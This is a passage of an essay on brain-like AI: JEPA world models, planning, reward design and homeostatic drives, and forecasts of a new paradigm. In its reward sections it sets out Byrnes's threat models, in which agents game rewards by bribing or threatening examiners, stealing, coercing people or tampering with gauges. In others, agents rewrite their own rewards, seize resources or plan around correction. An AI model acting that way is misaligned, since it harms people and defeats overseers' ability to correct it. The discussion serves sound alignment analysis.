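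An agent can plan much faster if its world model predicts embeddings instead of pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control model that Meta pretrained on internet video, needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a model that generates pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. But people can't read embeddings, so engineers can't simply watch what the agent expects to happen.

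If little of the picture changes when the agent acts, the encoder can also satisfy its training objective by ignoring the objects the agent is supposed to move, which makes the model hard to plan with. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) fixes this by also training the model to work out which action led from one embedding to the next. Success can also fall as plans get longer. In one experiment in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), it fell from 74.7% to 33.3% and then 14.0% as the planning horizon grew. On other tasks, the planner in *Fast-JEPA* (2026) succeeded 96.33% of the time. Predicting the end of a candidate plan directly worked as well as predicting every step, and took about half as long.

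Part of the trouble is that a frozen model repeats its mistakes. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), from New York University and LeCun's company AMI Labs, updates the model during planning. After each action, the program compares the predicted embedding with what the camera now shows, adjusts the last layers of the encoder and predictor with a single training step on the five most recent observations, and replans. The correction adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan.

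The researchers tested it in simulation, mostly on pushing blocks and steering through mazes. When trained on 1,000 examples of one block shape, the frozen model succeeded 28.1% of the time and the self-correcting one 60.8%. A frozen model trained on 16 times as much data reached only 43.5%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the correction raised success from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the program adjusted the predictor's first layer instead of its last. In the familiar maze, where the frozen model already did well, the correction made almost no difference.

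AdaJEPA, which the newsletter *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) presents as a world model that "keeps learning after training ends", does so only within a single task. It starts each new task from its pretrained weights, as a follow-up, *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), also describes. AdaJEPA combines planning with a brief form of continual learning. This learning changes the agent's expectations but not its goal, which remains the image it was given, so research on how animals acquire desires explains little about it.

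*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which also uses joint-embedding models, asks what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Its main example is a boat in an unseen current. Suppose the model predicts that steering east will take the boat 10 metres east and that steering north will take it 10 metres north. The boat steers east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. The current evidently pushed it 3 metres south, so steering north would have left it about 7 metres north of its starting point. In general:

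estimated outcome of the other action = actual outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

The paper proves that a world model, however large, can't learn from ordinary experience alone what would have happened if a different action had been taken, because no recording shows the same moment twice with different actions. Its formula works under the added assumption that action and disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. In four simulated environments, the method raised the share of variation in the true alternative outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. When the task was to find an action that would have reached a goal in an event that had just happened, the corrected model succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect simulator but didn't know the actual outcome.

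The method fails when objects collide or when a disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does. It also handles only one step at a time, and it helps with later actions only if the disturbance persists. Even so, an agent that could tell a bad decision from bad luck would learn differently from one that relied on simple reward prediction errors. The second agent would lower the value it assigned to the eastward heading even if the current caused the bad result.

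The table classifies these systems. Planning with a world model and learning from reward turn out to be separable.

| System | How it uses a world model | Where its goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Planning model | Reward: points or a win |
| Dreamer 3 and 4 | Training simulator | Reward, which the model learns to predict |
| Genie 3 | Training simulator | It has none |
| SIMA 2 | Implicit knowledge | A user's instructions |
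| Induction Labs' model | Training simulator, or a predictor with no agent attached | It has none |
| V-JEPA 2-AC and AdaJEPA | Planning model | A picture of the desired result |

### Do language models need a separate model?

Defenders of language models argue that a network can't predict text about the world so well without having learned how the world works. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence for this in a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match.

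Such knowledge can be patchy, however. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer trained on New York taxi routes. It gave almost perfect directions, but when they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. The street map they reconstructed from its answers made no geographical sense.

The best evidence for the defenders of language models is now GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context management. The test requires working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, which is roughly what a world model is for. Astra is a language model, and no one has described a separate planning module in it. But actions in the test have clear effects, so the result is weaker evidence about the cluttered physical settings where LeCun expects language models to fail.

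The best experiment on the other side comes from Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, to copy the same Minecraft players that Dreamer 4 learned from. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and the Gemma agent in 11%, even though Gemma 3 had seen far more data in pretraining. Some of the gap reflects reinforcement learning, which only Dreamer 4 received. But Dreamer 4 did better even before that, when both agents were only copying people. Learning to predict video had apparently taught it something useful about acting that Gemma 3's general knowledge did not provide. Gemma 3 was far weaker than the leading language models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with one of those.

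MuZero's Atari results also suggest that a network can absorb the benefits of search during training. If so, a large enough language model might absorb most of what a planning model would give it. Language models can also plan in words, for example by writing "if I delete this file, the tests will fail" before choosing a command. This blurs the distinction between implicit knowledge and a planning model, because the language model consults its own predictions.

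Planning in words still differs from the brain-like design in how the system evaluates what it predicts. MuZero scores each predicted future with a value estimate. In Byrnes's account of the man who remembers some candy, the thought assessors and steering subsystem do the scoring. A language model usually proposes an action, predicts its result and judges that result using the same network and the same stream of text. Research on how drives score imagined outcomes would therefore apply better to MuZero than to a chatbot, even if the chatbot planned equally well.

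Some developers are strengthening language models' predictions without adding a module. When an agent practises with a terminal, standard reinforcement learning adjusts only the model's predictions of its own commands. *ECHO* also trains the model to predict the terminal's replies, using the same runs. In *PatchWorld*, by contrast, a language model reads recordings of an environment and writes a program that simulates it. Many programs can reproduce the same recording, including one that memorises every step, so the method has to favour compact programs that are likely to work in new situations. An agent that planned with such a program would have an explicit planning model that engineers could read, unlike a JEPA.

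Planning models already exist, but mostly in games, simulated block-pushing and laboratory robots, while general-purpose agents depend on implicit knowledge. An experiment like the one Schrittwieser and colleagues ran on MuZero would show whether this is changing. A company would have to release a general-purpose agent with a planning model and let independent testers switch off its lookahead. The forecast would deserve considerably more confidence if the agent's success on unfamiliar jobs lasting several hours then fell by half, and if the best language-model agent with the same computing budget could not match the agent with lookahead on. If the agent did almost as well without lookahead, as MuZero did in Atari, developers would have little reason to keep the planning model in the finished product.

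## Will AI systems have built-in rewards like human drives?

A world model predicts the results of an agent's actions, but the agent also needs a way to score those results. In animals, much of this scoring comes from innate drives, while in AI systems it comes from engineers. An AI system's motivation can resemble an animal's only if the system keeps part of that scoring after training.

### Where reward sits today

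When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning (RL), the reward comes from outside the model. Sutskever described the usual procedure in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model takes thousands of steps to produce a solution to a problem, a program grades the solution, and training uses that one grade to adjust every step. The grader can also be a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers release the model without the grader, so nothing that happens to the released model counts as reward.

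A released model can still read a score. Suppose a company uses a language model to run an online shop and shows it each day's profit. The model may work hard to raise the figure because its instructions tell it to, but the figure is only information. If profit were a reward, an unexpectedly good day would make the model more likely to repeat whatever it had done beforehand, even if nobody had told it to care about profit.

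A rat learns from reward in this way every time it drinks. Several researchers want AI systems to do the same, but they disagree about what should count as reward.

### Rewards from measured results

In the most influential recent proposal, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) favour "grounded" rewards, which measure a consequence of what the agent did. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an answer is good without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. An expert who grades cake recipes by reading them can't reward a recipe whose merits she fails to recognise, so Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on global warming from measured carbon dioxide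 levels.

Using a single fixed measurement as the reward would make a poor general assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a separate neural network that computes the reward. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output one number that depends on the user's goal. Users' reports of how satisfied they were would be used to adjust this network. The agent would learn from plentiful measurements, while a small amount of human feedback determined which ones counted.

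In an invented example, a user asks for help with fitness, and the reward network gives equal weight to steps and sleep. The agent learns to suggest late walks, which raise the step score by 3 and lower the sleep score by 1, so each suggestion earns a reward of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. When the user complains that she is exhausted, her feedback shifts the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The same suggestion now earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the agent learns to stop making it.

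Engineers have built parts of this. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker's verdict is a grounded reward, and AlphaProof used it at very large scale, but the checker never changes and has no user to satisfy. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes a method that learns different reward functions for different users. This matters because a click doesn't mean the same thing from everyone. For example, older adults click on clickbait more often, so a recommender system that treats every click as success will send them more of it. But choosing what to show someone is much simpler than advising her for a year, and Silver and Sutton only sketch the full combination.

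Silver and Sutton also base their main safety argument on adjustable reward. A system that maximised paperclip production could do great damage, but its reward function could be changed in response to people's alarm before it went too far. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that neither method guarantees perfect alignment. They also expect that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they stop thinking in human terms.

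### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes shares Silver and Sutton's forecast that RL agents will become the dominant kind of AI, but in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) he argues that the rewards they propose would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die. His argument relies on two kinds of failure that alignment researchers have long discussed.

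In specification gaming, the reward function rewards something its designers didn't want. If the reward depends on the steps a fitness tracker records, an agent could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent given five years to improve someone's Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn and steal money that might help pay for tuition.

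In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may be fine but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with its value function, which it learned from past rewards and which can be wrong about plans unlike anything it has tried. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although it would be highly rewarding, because their learned values count against it. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which changes how rewarding opioids are to them. This is admirable in a person, but an engineer would worry about an agent that rewrote its own reward function because it disliked what the rewards were leading it to do.

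Byrnes argues that user feedback doesn't solve the problem. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that a system which understood people's distress signals would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. Byrnes answers that if distress signals lower the reward, the agent can also raise its reward by forcing or altering people so that they show less distress. He imagines the reward network as choosing weights for a hundred measurements, from body mass index to company profits. If every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour in a powerful enough agent, he argues, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

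Byrnes's examples depend on an agent that can threaten, steal or deceive successfully. For weaker agents, he accepts that engineers can watch what goes wrong, switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. Silver and Sutton rely on much the same process, so the disagreement is about whether that process would keep working once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton don't say how the agent would come to accept being corrected, which seems to me the weakest part of their proposal.

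Commenters on Byrnes's essay offered some grounds for optimism. One asked whether developers would have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, in which case alignment researchers could use their solution. Another pointed out that people sometimes refuse to game their own rewards, as when a captured revolutionary dies under torture rather than end the pain by giving up a secret. Human brains learn by some mixture of ordinary methods, the commenter argued, so some such mixture must be able to produce an agent that refuses. Byrnes also thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists. He would like to copy the part of the human reward function that makes kindness feel worthwhile, but he says that nobody yet knows how that part works.

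### LeCun's fixed drives

LeCun's 2022 blueprint keeps the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. In a robot, excessive force on a limb might act as pain and a low battery as hunger. A legged robot might feel good when it stands up, meets something new, or perceives joy in people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour as a discomfort. LeCun expects such machines to have the equivalent of emotions.

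The planners that LeCun's colleagues have built since then contain very little of this. V-JEPA 2-AC and AdaJEPA take their goals from images, so their cost function lasts only as long as the task. Engineers have built the part of the design that uses a cost function, but have not yet given it lasting drives.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes criticised LeCun's list of drives. An agent that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to gain control over its power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, because people might hurt it or fail to keep it entertained. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate, which may be true, but Byrnes's argument requires only a goal that people could obstruct. Leaving out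 hunger and pain would not solve the problem, because almost any long-term goal raises it. Byrnes also suspects that an agent without curiosity might not work at all.

The drives that should make the agent kind worry him more. LeCun describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out one way to build them:

1. People label frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful or in pain.
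2. Engineers combine the labels into one score and train a network to predict it.
3. They freeze this network and install it in the cost module.

An agent with this drive might strap people into beds and keep them on heroin, because its scoring network could give their delirious gratitude a very high score. The network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had labelled, and the critic plans unlike any the agent had carried out. Because a planner looks for the plan with the best score, it would tend to find cases where these scores were wrong.

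In the comments on that essay, one reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that those variables change as the world model learns, whereas the cost module is supposed to stay fixed, and he was unsure how to reconcile the two. A similar problem arises in the brain, where the genome has to attach an instinct to a concept the cortex hasn't learned yet. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this with thought assessors. If he is right, neuroscience could help with the problem in LeCun's design.

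Others have been more favourable. A LessWrong discussion of *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* suggests that a separate, fixed cost module would make an agent much easier to interpret, although it leaves open how engineers would specify the costs. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes architectural changes that might answer Byrnes's objections. With a separate module, engineers would at least know where to look for the agent's basic purposes, which they don't with a language model, but they would still have to decide what those purposes should be.

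### Curiosity

Of the drives on LeCun's list, curiosity has been useful in AI for the longest. Researchers have studied it since at least the early 2000s under the name of intrinsic motivation. The agent receives reward for reaching unfamiliar states, or for events that its own model failed to predict:

curiosity reward = size of the agent's prediction error

A robot rewarded for its prediction errors gets a large reward the first time it drops a cup, because it predicts the result badly. After fifty cups it predicts the crash well and gets almost no reward, so it moves on to something else. This rule can go wrong with random static on a television screen, which the robot will never learn to predict and so might keep watching for the reward.

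Silver and Sutton mention curiosity among the classic methods that help RL agents find new behaviour and escape poor routines. Engineers generally use it to gather experience in training, especially when other rewards are rare. A curiosity reward comes from the agent's own predictions, so it needs no human grader and could keep running in a released product. An agent that learned on the job might benefit from this, but the company that owned it would have to accept experiments that left some customers worse off.

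### Agents that get thirsty

Researchers have copied hunger and thirst more directly than any other drives. Both are part of homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as water, salt and temperature. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce the drives their needs create. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined this with reinforcement learning in 2011. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the results.

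A homeostatic agent has internal variables, each with a set point, the level at which it would ideally stay. The drive function combines the gaps into one number:

drive = (Σ |set point − level|^m)^(1/n)

The agent's reward for any event is the fall in drive that the event causes:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an agent has one variable, water, with a set point of 10, and each drink adds 1. If m = 4 and n = 2, the drive is the square of the gap between the water level and the set point.

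| Water level before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 | +9 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is worth three times as much to the thirstier agent, and it is unpleasant to an agent that has had enough. The difference between the first two rows depends on m being larger than n. If m and n were equal, the drive would be the gap itself, and a drink would earn 1 at either level. Yoshida and colleagues choose a larger m to reproduce the experimental finding that animals work harder for water the longer they have gone without it.

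A second unmet need reduces the reward for a drink. If the agent at level 8 is also 3 units short of food, its drive is √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.8, before the drink and √(1⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.1, after it, so the drink now earns only about 0.8. The formula also makes the agent cautious. At level 5, a guaranteed drink earns 9, whereas an even chance of two drinks or none earns 8 on average.

An agent can't gain reward overall by making itself thirsty and then drinking. It loses 21 when its water level falls from 8 to 5, and gets the same 21 back later, when discounting makes it worth less. Yoshida and colleagues report more generally that, with discounting, an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the set points over time. This closes one loophole of the kind Byrnes describes, but the agent could still seize the water supply or tamper with the gauge that reports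 its water level.

Because these agents learn to predict, they can also act before a need arises. In one simulation, a bell rang shortly before an animal's surroundings turned cold. At first its body temperature dropped on every trial, but with experience it began to shiver when the bell rang, warming itself just enough to offset the cold.

Researchers have built homeostatic agents that take images as input and control simulated bodies. Some learned to walk only because they had to reach food. Zack Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own sub-agent and let the sub-agents compete to choose the next action, which helped in complicated, changing environments. Yoshida and others have also run a homeostatic agent on a real robot. All of these are research prototypes, far smaller and much narrower in ability than a commercial language model.

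A few experiments extend the method to other agents' needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some agents can observe a partner's internal state as well as their own. To get such an agent to help, a designer has to make the partner's condition affect the agent's own. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores such a link with small networks that choose among a handful of actions. This tiny experiment is among the most literal attempts to give an AI system a social drive.

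### Emotions as value functions

Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions help make people effective agents. When Patel asked what emotions would correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing".

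A value function could help language models learn sooner. Under the usual procedure, a model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing from them until it gives a final answer. With a value function, it could recognise the dead end and learn at once that starting down that path was a mistake, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that she has blundered before the game ends.

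Sutskever went further and suggested that evolution hard-coded the way emotions influence people's value functions. He thinks emotions are simple enough that researchers might be able to map them out, and that this simplicity is why they still serve people well in a world very different from the one they evolved in. Hunger is an exception, since it guides people badly where food is plentiful. His proposal is close to Byrnes's picture of innate circuits acting on learned predictions, but Sutskever wants an agent that learns quickly and decides sensibly, which it could do without caring about anyone.

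Value functions have long been used in RL, but developers rely on them less when they train language models. Patel mentioned a concern from the developers of DeepSeek's R1 model that it may be too hard to tell from an unfinished chain of reasoning whether it will succeed. Sutskever dismissed this as a lack of faith in deep learning and expected value functions to come into use, though he said that anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly. Nobody has publicly shown a large model with built-in emotions of the kind he described, and he declined in the interview to explain his ideas about why people learn so much more reliably than models.

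### Have researchers neglected the reward function?

Byrnes has called for a new field of reward function design. He points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but changing it can transform what the agent does. If engineers reward a program like AlphaZero for losing at Othello instead of winning, it will become superhuman at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on RL spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in NeuroAI, the field that connects neuroscience with AI, where he says researchers study how reward trains the cortex and basal ganglia but "approximately nobody" cares about the reward function itself.

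His view of RL has support from people who work on drives. Yoshida and colleagues write that traditional models define reward more or less arbitrarily. Engineers do put effort into particular rewards, but they mostly ask which one will teach a known task fastest. *The Reward Problem* describes how the developers of a system for the video game Dota 2 had expert players choose and weight many signals from the game. When the developers rewarded the system only for winning and punished it only for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly.

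Byrnes's claim about the brain is too strong if it covers neuroscience as a whole. A 2022 study in *Nature* traced a pathway that carries information about the body's fluid balance from the hypothalamus to dopamine neurons, and found that mice can learn to prefer drinks that rehydrate them better. A 2025 study identified a hypothalamic circuit that seems to regulate the need for company much as other circuits regulate thirst. Researchers have also found that hunger makes mice less inclined to help one another. Homeostatic RL models connect some of this work to algorithms, which is the kind of research Byrnes wants.

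But he was talking about neuroscientists whose work bears on AI, and there his complaint is fairer. The literature on homeostatic models is small, and its best results concern water, salt and temperature, which are convenient to study because an experimenter can measure things like the salt in a rat's blood. There is no comparable way to measure loyalty or guilt. Byrnes guesses that the human reward function would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that only some of them matter for AI. Neuroscientists have made progress on the lines about thirst, which an AI office assistant has no use for, but they know much less about the lines that could make an agent value people's welfare.

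### Who would pay for drives?

Companies have strong reasons to want a better learning algorithm, since an agent that needs half as much practice to learn a job immediately lowers its developer's costs. Companies have less reason to copy human drives, because an employer wants an agent that pursues whatever task it receives, and boredom or hunger would get in the way. Robots are an exception, because a machine that works unattended has to keep its battery charged and its motors cool, and a homeostatic reward would let it learn to balance those needs against its work.

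Demand for social drives is even weaker, partly because language models already behave kindly most of the time. Byrnes attributes this to pretraining, from which they pick up the habits of the people who wrote the text. Agents that learned mainly from experience would not pick up those habits, so their developers might need a reward that made them behave kindly. The developers might not notice this need early on. Byrnes expects RL agents to earn large profits for years without such a reward, because an agent that depends on people's approval has selfish reasons to behave well.

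The forecast is therefore more plausible for rewards that operate while a system is in use than for rewards that resemble human drives. A reward that came with continual learning might be just a weighted list of sales, error rates and customer ratings. An agent with such a list could still count as brain-like AI, but research on human affection would be of little help in understanding it.

A simple experiment could reveal whether a commercial agent had a built-in reward system. Testers would change an internal quantity that its reward depends on, as the experimenters did with the rats' sodium, without changing its instructions or notes. If the agent immediately began to seek things it had avoided, and then formed lasting habits around them, it would have something that works like a drive. To show that the drive resembled a human one, its makers would also have to publish a reward function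 that includes a term for other people's welfare and is based on findings about the brain. The agent would then have to help a stranger without being told to, even though doing so set back its task and it had no reason to expect anyone to find out.

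## Will something brain-like replace language models, or will they get there first?

The four features are reaching AI systems one at a time, mostly in separate systems. Byrnes expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, rather than the features building up gradually until a chatbot resembles a brain. He thinks this algorithm will overtake language models and become superintelligent within about two years of its first impressive results. His critics think that language models will become superintelligent first, or that any successor will arrive slowly and may not resemble a brain.

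### The cortex as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and that developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. His evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm.

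Someone who doubts that the cortex is so uniform can apply the argument to the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah. Some compact algorithm can therefore learn almost anything. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes takes this as a sign that nobody has discovered the algorithm yet, since a complete and correct theory would yield a simulation that could do what the cortex does.

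Byrnes also thinks that language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. One reader called this an insane standard, because hardly any human could meet it. Byrnes answered that he meant it as an example, not a definition. He wanted to jolt people who think nothing is harder than the hardest exam questions.

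If a much better algorithm exists, companies that spend billions on AI might have found it already. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely turn up many years after they became possible, but it does happen. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and statisticians were confused about causation for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. The suitcase is a weak comparison, though, because nobody was spending billions to improve luggage. The cortex is better evidence because it shows that a general learning algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show that engineers will find it within a few decades, or that a clumsier method can't reach the same abilities first.

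### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes expects the new algorithm to seem useless for a long time and then improve very fast. Language models became capable quickly because they gained human knowledge through imitation, but he thinks relying on that knowledge also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. He argues that once it could reach human-level understanding on its own, it could surpass that level with more training and trivial extra research.

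He also cites children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

Byrnes guesses that researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first clearly important results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run.

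His estimate of the computing power needed is just as unusual. He thinks one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, could be enough to train a human-level system and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Ten of them would finish in 23 days, which roughly fits his expectation that a small team could train such a system in a couple of weeks. But the estimate rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

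He also expects neuroscience to help at the end, because researchers who understood the brain's algorithm in outline could turn to some 100,000 papers about its details whenever they got stuck. In July 2026 he added a note on the many small improvements that have made language models more efficient. He thinks the usual account of these improvements is somewhat misleading, and that they come from language models' heavy use of data and computation, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

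Byrnes says this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", counting from 2025, but stresses that nobody knows. In reply to people who think that is too soon, he points out that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in the five years after 2018. He has only his own impression of how far researchers have got to offer people who expect it sooner.

### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in a comment under the essay. He expects developers to build weaker, less efficient versions of any new algorithm first, and to combine them with language models. He thinks that someone would use a huge cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

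An approach with a simple core may still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt says he could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree most about imitation. Greenblatt sees no reason why developers couldn't make a brain-like learner imitate far more than any person does. Byrnes asked him to picture a module in a woman's brain that made her repeat whatever her friend Bob said in the same situation. The module would hinder her, he argued, because when Bob said something baffling she would copy it instead of asking what he meant. Predicting what Bob would say is useful, but Byrnes doesn't count that as imitation. Greenblatt answered that the label doesn't matter as long as data from humans can make a new system useful earlier.

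The history of Go supports both of them. DeepMind's first AlphaGo started by imitating human players, and a successor that learned without human games overtook it. Greenblatt also used Go to estimate how long the climb past human level might take. He estimated that AlphaZero gained between two and four standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, gaining the same 5.5 standard deviations would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or almost 40,000 times the computation.

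A few companies could afford even that much computation. But a hobbyist could not build such a system, and the developers who did would have months or years to watch it improve.

Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and engineers could expect gradual gains from copying the parts. A third replied that a modern steam engine copied part by part may not run until the last piece is added, even though inventors developed it through a series of cruder machines.

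Byrnes suggested that language models resemble the older Go programs, which were nearly as good as strong humans until AlphaGo overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models would automate a good deal of human work before a very expensive system replaced them, which isn't what Byrnes predicts. I find Greenblatt more convincing on speed, because developers have good reasons to combine a promising new method with whatever already works. Even if something very different from language models replaces them, Greenblatt doesn't think it will probably be brain-like.

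### What LeCun and Sutton say

LeCun, like Byrnes, has a low opinion of language models, but for a different reason. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said at a conference in Seoul in October 2026 that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) summarizes his view that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world.

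He supports this with some arithmetic, which a Chinese news article by 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports from an interview. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

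16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the model has read. LeCun concludes that developers will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Much of the child's visual data is repetitive, because one moment looks nearly the same as the next. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason with almost none of that data. Developers also train many language models on images. The comparison may support Byrnes more than LeCun, since the child seems to gain far more general ability from a similar number of bytes.

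Sutton would have systems learn from the results of their own actions, whereas LeCun would add video. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" recommended search as well as learning, and language models have relied much more on learning, so he can criticise them without contradicting it.

Sutton, Byrnes and LeCun all expect language models to be replaced, but they propose different replacements. Reward is central to Sutton's and Byrnes's designs but has only a small role in LeCun's. If LeCun's approach replaced language models, the new systems would plan with world models, as brains apparently do, but might have little that neuroscientists would recognise as motivation.

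### How long until a new paradigm?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think language models can't become generally intelligent and conclude that there is no hurry. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. Suppose T years have passed since the last one. If the next is more than t years away, the whole gap is longer than T + t, so the time already past makes up less than T/(T + t) of it. A random moment falls in that early part of the gap with probability T/(T + t). The chance that the next breakthrough comes within t years is what remains:

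P = t / (T + t)

The chance reaches 50% when t equals T, and 25% when t is a third of T. Alexander counts from the transformer in 2017, nine years earlier, and from modern deep learning in 2010, sixteen years earlier. He chose these dates because sceptics such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong at the transformer, and Marcus would also combine deep learning with something else. This gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. People who expect language models to succeed often give similar dates, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to relax.

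Alexander's list of landmarks contains other dates, and the result depends heavily on which one starts the clock.

| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
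| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
| First neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 13% |

Counting from the invention of the transformer is a reasonable way to estimate when the next big advance of any kind will come. Byrnes is waiting for a more specific advance, the discovery of the brain's learning algorithm. Nobody has ever found that algorithm, so the count arguably starts in the 1950s, when researchers first began building artificial neural networks. That gives a 13% chance of finding it within ten years.

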